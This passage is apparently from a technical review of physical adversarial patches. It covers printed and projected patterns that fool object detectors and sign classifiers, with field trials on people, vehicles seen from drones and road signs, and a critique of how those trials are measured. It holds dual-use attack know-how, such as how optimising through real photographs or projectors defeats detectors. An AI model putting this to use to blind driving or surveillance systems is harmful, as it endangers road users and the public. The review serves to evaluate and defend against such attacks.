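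If the process returns something close to its input, the simplest approximation is to pretend that it changes nothing. Its derivative is then 1, and the attacker applies the model's gradient at the captured image directly to the design:

$$\nabla_p S(d(p)) \approx \nabla_c S(c)\Big|_{c=d(p)}$$

Here *d* is the real process. This version is called the straight-through estimator.

Suppose a printer and camera together darken every value by a fifth, and the detector's score is lowest when the model receives a certain texel at 0.40. An attacker who ignores the hardware sets the texel to 0.40, and the model receives 0.32. With the straight-through estimator, the attacker photographs the print and computes the model's gradient at 0.32, which shows that a brighter value would lower the score. Repeated corrections bring the texel to 0.50, which the model receives as 0.40. The estimator assumes that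 the derivative of the received value with respect to the texel is 1, when it is actually 0.8, so each correction is a quarter too large but in the right direction.

Athalye and colleagues found that attacks that approximate only the derivative often need more steps, because each step is inexact. When they also used the approximation in place of the real process in the forward direction, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another. They attacked software defences, not printers, but the result suggests that an accurate image of the patch may matter more than an exact derivative.

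The straight-through estimator fails when changing a texel doesn't produce a similar change at the same place in the photograph. If the photograph is misaligned by one texel, each texel in a fine chequerboard receives the gradient for a neighbour of the opposite colour. If a printer makes all reds above 0.8 look the same, optimisation may keep raising a texel's red value past 0.8 without changing the print.

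### Small perturbations that survive capture

Xu and colleagues used the straight-through estimator in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They applied the actual distortions in the forward pass but treated them as having no effect when computing the gradient. For whole images, they limited the change to an ε of 8, about 3 per cent of the full range.

When the perturbations were optimised using photographs, the classifier got none of the six printed images right, compared with three for ordinary perturbations of the same size. Six images are too few to estimate how often this would work, but the result shows that a perturbation doesn't have to be bold to survive being printed and photographed.

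Early tests by Kurakin and colleagues show why an attacker might want feedback from photographs. Printing and photographing undid 72 per cent of their least-likely-label attacks on randomly chosen images at an ε of 16. When they selected images where the attack had fooled the classifier with at least 80 per cent confidence on screen, printing and photographing undid 88 per cent. They took this as a sign that the most confident attacks depend most on fine detail. The classifier had also recognised the selected images correctly before the attack, which may have made them easier to recover.

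A patch needs more than the straight-through estimator, because its size, angle and position in the image can change between views. Xu and colleagues therefore added a differentiable renderer, which calculates how each texel contributes to each pixel of the scene, so that the gradient can be traced back from the image to the correct part of the patch. In a driving simulator, patches limited to small changes reduced the detector's AP to 4.22 per cent, close to the zero that unrestricted patches achieved.

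These results suggest that patterns don't have to be large and bold to survive capture. Faint perturbations may fail in ordinary tests because the attacker optimised them for the wrong image, not because a camera can't record them. However, the patch result comes from a simulator, not a real printer and sensor. The printed perturbations covered whole images, so an attacker would need to control everything in the part of the view that the classifier processes. Bold patterns still work better when the attacker doesn't know the camera, because they tolerate larger errors.

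### Learning with a projector

Printing a new patch at every step is slow, but a projector can change the pattern immediately. Biton and colleagues used one to optimise patches. Their system projects a pattern onto an object, photographs the scene, runs the detector on the photograph and updates the pattern. It repeats this until the detector's confidence is low enough or it reaches a set number of steps.

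In the paper's opening example, a detector recognised a cup with a confidence of 1.0. A digitally optimised patch lowered this to 0.4 on screen, but the confidence returned to 1.0 when the patch was printed. A patch learned with the projector hid the cup from the detector completely.

A larger comparison used five kinds of object and two detectors. Average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a patch added digitally and 0.90 with the same patch printed. Biton and colleagues blame the difference on colour errors and camera noise. They found that 99.34 per cent of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but this figure includes even the smallest changes, which are also common between photographs of an unchanged scene.

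For the main laboratory tests, they used a stop sign 30 centimetres wide, a miniature car, a potted plant and a cup, at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. They adapted two existing attacks: DPatch, which optimises a patch's pixels, and NAP, which produces more natural-looking patches. The table shows the detector's average confidence over ten runs. The last column uses the higher confidence from the stereo camera's two views.

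| Attack and detector | Object | Printed patch | Projected patch, one lens | Projected patch, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | Car | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | Plant | 0.99 | 0 | 0.04 |
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | Cup | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| NAP, Faster R-CNN | Car | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| NAP, Faster R-CNN | Cup | 1.00 | 0 | 0.74 |
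| NAP, Faster R-CNN | Plant | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The projected patches worked far better than the printed ones, though results varied between runs. In a January 2025 version of the study, Biton and colleagues reported confidences of 0.16 for the car, 0.26 for the plant and 0.15 for the cup with DPatch and one lens. In one case, using a second lens raised confidence in the cup from 0 to 0.74 under NAP.

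#### Learning or light?

The projected patches were optimised in the scene rather than digitally like the printed ones, but they were also made of light rather than ink. A projector can brighten the object and its surroundings, which might lower the detector's confidence whatever the pattern.

For the plant, Faster R-CNN's confidence under NAP was 0.93 without a patch, 0.81 with a digital patch on screen, 0.90 with a print and 0.46 with a projection. If learning in the scene had only prevented the losses caused by printing, the projected patch should have lowered confidence about as much as the digital one. It lowered confidence much more, so either the attack found a stronger pattern in the scene or the projector's light itself helped.

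The projected patches also changed the image about four times as much as the printed ones, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences (26,296 versus 6,606). The printed figure is lower than the 8,264 that noise alone produced in an unchanged scene. A bold patch should change the image more than noise does, so the prints may have been too faint to make a good baseline.

Biton and colleagues did not project the digitally optimised patch, which would have separated the effect of learning from the effect of light. They also did not project a random pattern, which would have shown how much effect the light had without any optimisation. A comparison with printed patches optimised through a measured colour mapping would have been a stronger test, but they did not make one.

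#### Where it worked and where it did not

In 81 further runs with DPatch and the miniature car, the results depended heavily on position. The median fall in confidence was 0.65 per cent at 0.5 metres, 16 per cent at 1 metre and 77 per cent at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector missed the car even without a patch. The attack was therefore strongest near the limit of the detector's range, where the main test with the car also took place.

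The median fall was 45 per cent when the camera faced the car directly, but only 11 and 6 per cent at 20 degrees to either side. In a separate test with cups, projection hid white, light grey and yellow ones completely but lowered confidence in a blue one by only 45 per cent. Raising the room lighting from 100 to 400 lux had no clear effect, but 400 lux is far dimmer than daylight.

Outdoors, the method reduced a detector's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to 0 and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. Confidence rose and fell during learning, which Biton and colleagues attribute to changes in the scene between captures.

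They prefer learning in the scene only when the target stays still, has a suitable surface and is in clear view of the projector. Printed patches are better for hollow objects, such as bicycles, and for moving objects, which the projection can't follow in real time. Printed patches are also less conspicuous.

Projected patches did not always transfer better to other detectors either. In the January 2025 version's 38 comparisons, which cover both the original detectors and others, the projected patch lowered confidence more in 21, the digital patch did so in nine, and the two tied in eight. One of those nine, the stop sign under NAP, was against Faster R-CNN, the detector both patches were meant to fool. However, the digital patches in these comparisons were on screen, so printing had not weakened them.

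### More realism, fewer views

A real photograph includes distortions that nobody has thought to model, but it shows the patch from only one position, under one kind of light. An attacker who wants a patch to work at seven distances, seven angles and three light levels would need 14,700 photographs to cover all 147 combinations at each of 100 optimisation steps. EOT can simulate these variations, though less accurately.

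Some methods need real measurements only at the start. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, modelled how their projector, camera and scene alter light and used the model to compute projected attacks on classifiers. Attacks computed without this calibration failed in their set-up. Calibration removes the need to take photographs during optimisation, but it must account for how different parts of the scene reflect each colour, so a new scene may need new measurements.

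An attacker could also photograph the patch from a few positions and simulate the rest. How well this worked would depend on whether the important errors came from the hardware, which stays the same as the camera moves, or from the changing view. Learning from real photographs could be worth the effort for a fixed camera facing a stationary object. For a patch that passing cars will photograph, Yuan and Zhang's test is more relevant because it keeps one patch fixed and varies the camera's path, distance and angle within a reconstruction of a real scene. A patch that succeeds only near the position where the attacker optimised it would do poorly in that test, however realistic the original photographs were.

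## How well do printed patches work in field trials?

Results from real cameras range from a patch hiding a person in 115 of 120 photographs to patches having no effect in 22 drone videos. They vary partly because the patches and cameras differ, and partly because researchers count successes differently.

### Extra boxes

A patch can greatly lower a detector's average precision (AP) without hiding anyone, because AP also falls when the detector draws boxes that match no person. Suppose a detector finds all 10 people in a set of photographs. A patch then causes 30 false boxes, each with a higher confidence than any correct box. The detector still finds every person, so the attack success rate (ASR) is zero. But only 10 of its 40 boxes are correct, and AP drops to 25 per cent or less.

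Wei and colleagues compared their own patch with T-SEA, the attack that Cao and colleagues built on. In digital tests, T-SEA lowered AP to 21.2, while their patch lowered it only to 37.7. Yet T-SEA hid fewer people, with an ASR of 44.5 per cent compared with 54.4. In the images, they saw that the detector often drew several boxes on one person. On six real cameras, the printed T-SEA patch hid the person in 1 of 120 photographs.

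The extra boxes explain why AP and ASR disagree on screen, but not why an ASR of 44.5 per cent fell almost to zero in the photographs, since ASR ignores false boxes. Different scoring may be part of the reason. Wei and colleagues counted a photograph as a failed attack if the detector put a box on the person, even one that covered only half the body. Their digital ASR counts correct detections, and a box around half a body often overlaps too little with the whole person to be correct, so the same result could count as a success on screen and a failure in a photograph. Printing and photographing the patch may account for the rest of the drop.

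Attacking a detector is likely to produce partial boxes. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu and colleagues explain that a detector usually considers hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidate boxes for one object and keeps the one with the highest confidence. If a patch suppresses only that box, the detector keeps the next best one, so the attacker has to suppress them all.

Hartnett and colleagues used an attack that tends to create false boxes, which can greatly reduce AP even when the detector still finds nearly as many vehicles as before. In one of their digital tests, on images from a low-flying drone, their larger patch reduced the detector's mean AP from 0.71 to 0.02 but its mean recall only from 0.77 to 0.73.

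### Covering part of the target

Shrestha and colleagues found that most of the apparent success of their roof patches against detectors came from simply having an object of that size on the vehicle. In simulation against the detector FCOS, for example, their printable patch had an attack success rate of 5.3 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for the unoptimised design. They attributed between half and nine tenths of the success rate to the object's presence alone. Their figures for Faster R-CNN give only about a third, but those for the other three detectors fall within that range.

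An object can cause a missed detection without disturbing the detector much. In three successful attacks on the detector RetinaNet examined by Shrestha and colleagues, the vehicles scored between 0.57 and 0.90 before the attack, and most of the scores that remained afterwards were between 0.42 and 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5. Covering the roof can also make a vehicle easier to find. The segmentation model SegFormer-B0 often missed much of a box truck's plain body, and a grey square on the roof improved its outline of the truck in 96 per cent of views. A trial that compares only patched and bare vehicles could therefore overstate or understate the pattern's effect.

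The same problem affects tests on people. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu and colleagues digitally pasted several patches of the same size onto images of people and measured the average precision (AP) of three detectors.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Random pixels | 52.0 | 70.0 | 59.8 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Detail from a painting by Seurat | 43.4 | 62.6 | 51.6 |
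| Patch optimised on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |

A plain grey patch produced more than half of the optimised patch's effect on Faster R-CNN, but less than a third on YOLOv2. Wu and colleagues chose the painting because it looks like the optimised patch, which has similar figures and umbrellas, but it did not consistently do better than grey. Random pixels were the weakest control on all three detectors, so a trial with no other control may overstate the effect of the optimised pattern.

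### What a run of failures can show

If a patch never works in a trial, its true success rate could still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to a chosen small value α:

$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

If a patch fails in all 21 trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3 per cent. A patch that works 13.3 per cent of the time would fail 21 times in a row about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent takes 59 failures in a row, and 1 per cent takes 299.

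The sample size is easy to overestimate in video tests. A hundred consecutive frames of a parked car are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred separate trials.

### Aerial views

#### Decals on model vehicles

The figure of 21 failures comes from a trial by Shrestha and colleagues. They printed their decal at a reduced size, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it from the same position. A model one-fiftieth the size of a real vehicle fills the same number of pixels at one-fiftieth the distance, according to the pinhole formula. The researchers had planned to recover the camera's position from a printed frame of markers but reassembled the frame incorrectly, so they calculated the equivalent altitude from the vehicle's length in each photograph.

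Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to altitudes within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph in those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

In simulation, the decal succeeded in 12.1 per cent of nearly overhead views. The trial can't exclude that rate, because it is below the bound of 13.3 per cent. A decal with a true success rate of 12.1 per cent would fail 21 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. Three more independent failures would have excluded the simulated rate.

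Even the bound of 13.3 per cent is probably too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position are likely to give similar results. If each position counted as a single trial, the bound would be 35 per cent.

The three remaining pairs were the closest views of one vehicle. RetinaNet found the bare vehicle in two of them, and the decal succeeded in one of those, lowering the score from 0.57 to 0.36. This fits the simulation, where the success rate was much higher at low altitude, but one photograph without a control decal is very little evidence. In the main set, the average drop in the detector's confidence was about 0.01 or less at six of the seven positions and 0.15 at the seventh.

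Shrestha and colleagues do not extend these results to full-size vehicles. Scaling preserves the number of pixels, but it does not reproduce the surface finish, the haze between camera and target, or the movement of an aircraft.

#### A drone over the desert

Hartnett and colleagues tested patches on a real Jeep in the California desert. They fixed patches 1.2 metres wide to its roof and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone followed the Jeep, mostly at about 120 metres, and recorded 22 videos, which they ran through four versions of Faster R-CNN. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

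The researchers checked several possible reasons for the failure. Close-up phone photographs of the prints caused many false boxes, and a photograph of a white wall caused none, so the patterns had survived printing. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the desert itself wasn't the obstacle. But photographs of the Jeep with several patches on it produced no false boxes, which suggests that size or lighting was the problem.

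The patches' small size in the image could alone explain much of the failure. At 120 metres, a 1.2-metre patch would be only about 11 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame with the same field of view as the example camera. Hartnett and colleagues had optimised their patches at widths of 160 or 320 pixels. They optimised one patch over a range of sizes, but the smallest was still half its original width.

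The detectors Hartnett and colleagues used were also poorly suited to the footage. The one they trained on satellite images had a mean AP of only 0.05 on its own test set and labelled the Jeep variously as a haul truck, a truck and a building. They chose imperfect detectors deliberately, since a real user might have nothing better. But an attacker can expect less success against a detector that behaves differently in the footage than in the images used to compute the patch.

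#### Cars in a street and a car park

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports much better results. The researchers printed roof patches measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres and sets of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, to lay on the ground around a car. They filmed three cars in a street from a tenth-floor balcony and in a car park from a drone. The two trials differed in nearly every respect that should affect how well a patch works.

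| | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Height of camera | Mostly about 120 m | About 40 m and 60 m |
| Aim of the optimisation | Increase the detector's errors of every kind | Lower the highest object score |
| Size during optimisation | Fixed, except for one patch | Close to the print's real size in the scene |
| Other random changes | None | Angle, brightness, contrast and noise |
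| Images used to compute the patch | Public satellite and aerial datasets | Photographs of the same street and car park |
| Detector | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | One YOLOv3 that worked well at both sites |
| Result | No frame in which a patch worked | Object scores 25 to 80% lower |

The results therefore don't conflict. In Du and colleagues' trial, the attacker knew the detector, the place and roughly the camera's height, and optimised the patch for the size at which it would appear. Hartnett and colleagues tested an attacker who lacked most of that knowledge. So many conditions differed between the two trials that they can't show which mattered most.

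Du and colleagues filmed 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without, but did not film a printed control. They tested random patterns on screen, which gives a rough idea of how a printed control might have performed.

| Place and patch | Car | Fall in score with the printed patch | Fall with random patterns on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | Grey | 66–75% | 29% |
| Street, roof | White | 71–80% | 29% |
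| Street, around the car | Grey | 57% | 22% |
| Street, around the car | White | 25% | 22% |
| Car park, roof | Blue | 79% | 51% |
| Car park, roof | Grey | 49% | 51% |
| Car park, roof | White | 25% | 51% |

The last column is an average over many cars and comes from a slightly different calculation, so only large differences are meaningful. The roof patches clearly did more than a random pattern in the street, but in the car park only the patch on the blue car did. That car was in the shade and scored lower than the others even without a patch. The white car's score fell by only a quarter. A drop of that size would take a car from 0.9 to about 0.68, still well above the usual threshold of 0.5.

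#### On the roof or around the car?

The strips around the car were the best design in digital tests but not in print. In digital tests of the street, Du and colleagues lowered the object score by 81 per cent with the strips and by 71 per cent with a roof patch. Woo and Lee repeated these tests in 2026 and found reductions of 85.51 and 72.59 per cent. When the patches were printed, the roof patch outperformed the strips for both cars. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which a person laying out paper can't control the way a program can. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view.

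The strips' advantage in digital tests also depends on the measure. In Woo and Lee's tests, the roof patch lowered AP slightly more, to 5.98 compared with 7.46 for the strips. A random pattern on the roof lowered AP from 56.22 to 20.01, so the object's presence alone accounted for almost three quarters of the roof patch's effect.

Woo and Lee's figures for printed patches come from Du and colleagues' 2021 field trial, not from a second one. Woo and Lee describe the filming as part of their own study, but the caption of their results table cites Du and colleagues. All eleven values and the total numbers of frames match those Du and colleagues published. The comparisons of moving and parked cars, and of sun and shade, therefore also come from the 2021 trial.

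There is less independent evidence of a gap between simulation and reality than Shrestha and colleagues suggest. They cite Hartnett and colleagues and Woo and Lee as two independent studies in which printed aerial patches lost strength, but only Hartnett and colleagues ran an independent trial. Woo and Lee use numbers from a trial that Du and colleagues present as proof of a realistic threat.

### People

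The first printed attacks on person detectors were demonstrations with few measurements. Thys and colleagues showed in 2019 that a cardboard patch could hide the person holding it from YOLOv2, but they did not measure how often it worked with a camera. Later that year, in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu and colleagues tested their attack in simulation, then on posters, paper dolls and finally clothing, to find out where it lost strength.

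Clothing is harder because cloth folds and a shirt leaves the face, hands and legs uncovered. Wu and colleagues tried to account for the folds by randomly warping the pattern during optimisation. They reported both average precision (AP) and success rates at a fixed threshold, since a success rate is easier to interpret but depends on the threshold the researcher picks.

The strongest later results, from Cheng and colleagues and from Wei and colleagues, came under favourable conditions. In both trials, volunteers carried a flat sheet in front of the body, and the patch was tested on the same detector used to compute it. Results were less reliable when people wore the pattern and moved, as with Bagley and colleagues' superpixel patches. However, the coat with insulating squares still hid volunteers from a thermal camera as they turned.

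### Road signs and other flat objects

A road sign suits a printed patch because it is flat, rigid and fixed in place, but drivers look at signs and may notice the patch. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, therefore left the number or arrow in the middle of the sign alone and put the pattern around the edge. They used an existing program to trace each sign's outline, then trained a neural network to fill the border with a pattern close to the sign's own colours and texture.

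The researchers' success rate reached 90 per cent at best in tests that limited how often the attacker could query the model. They also printed altered signs, photographed them from various distances and angles, and report that the attack stayed effective. The targets were classifiers, which only name a sign. A car must first find the sign in a wide view of the road, and Lu and colleagues thought earlier sign attacks had avoided this step. The 90 per cent figure is the best result rather than the average, so it isn't an estimate of how often a driver would encounter the effect.

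#### How success varies with the view

Yuan and Zhang tested one printed patch from many positions instead of a few chosen ones. They used seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder), with about 305 photographs of each. Each patch was meant to make a classifier return a chosen label, and the overall success rate was 45 per cent. The table compares the photographs with digital composites and with *AdvScene*, their method of placing the patch in a 3D reconstruction of the scene.

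| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Composites | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |

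Beyond 3 metres, the patches worked less than half as often as they did from straight in front at close range. From a steep angle, the success rate was almost zero within a metre but 67 per cent at 1 to 3 metres, the highest in the table. Moving the camera back shouldn't make a patch so much stronger. The groups probably contain different mixtures of objects, with an easy target dominating the 1 to 3 metre group.

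The overall agreement of 93.54 per cent between composites and photographs is high partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. The average agreement across the eight groups is only about 81 per cent. The reconstruction reached about 94 per cent by the same calculation, but it overestimated success beyond 3 metres by 15 to 17 percentage points. This matters for road signs because a car usually needs to read them from further away than that.

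Yuan and Zhang then used the reconstructions to test patches in 59 scenes of single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, rendering 2,457 views of each scene. They did not print the patches, so the results are simulations based on real places. Each patch worked best near the view used to compute it and less well as the camera moved away or to the side. Larger patches worked better but failed in the same kinds of view.

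In the driving scenes, the loss also depended on which way the camera moved. A roadside sign is to one side of the car, so the camera's view of it becomes more or less oblique depending on the direction of movement. The two detectors tested, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also failed to detect the sign in different views. A single photograph in which a patch fools both could therefore be a poor guide to the risk with either one.

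The simulations support one explanation for the failure in the desert. Patches that Yuan and Zhang optimised without random transformations had almost no effect away from the original view. Adding random changes of size, angle and perspective during optimisation restored much of the effect, but adding only random blur, noise and compression hardly helped. Changing the weights on the non-printability and total variation penalties also made little difference.

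### Signs in commercial cars

A car's camera captures the same sign many times as the car approaches, and the driver depends on the whole system's output, not on the result for one frame. Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but these successes did not generalise, and overall success was much lower than tests on academic models had suggested. The researchers say one likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory after recognising it, even if later frames no longer show it.

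Memory makes it much harder to hide a sign. Suppose a patch hides a stop sign in 90 per cent of frames, and the car records 20 frames in which it could read the sign. If the frames are independent, the chance that the patch hides the sign in every one is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The system keeps the sign in memory if the patch fails in even one frame, so an attack that works in 90 per cent of frames would succeed on only 12 per cent of approaches.

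Neighbouring frames are not independent, because whatever makes the patch work in one usually persists in the next. If all 20 frames always gave the same result, the attack would succeed on 90 per cent of approaches. The true figure would lie between 12 and 90 per cent, and the success rate per frame isn't enough to work it out. Researchers would need to report how many whole approaches ended without the system recognising the sign.

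The majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017 would protect less well against this patch than memory would, because the patch hides the sign in most frames and the vote would almost always miss it. A system that remembers earlier detections has to detect the sign in only one frame. Its best chance is likely to come when the car is close and the sign is large, unless the patch also works best at that distance.

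Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If a false sign fools the system in 10 per cent of frames, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 independent frames is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A system can reduce this risk by accepting a sign only after recognising it in several frames in a row. But the same rule would make it easier for a patch to hide a real sign, because recognising the sign in one frame would no longer be enough.
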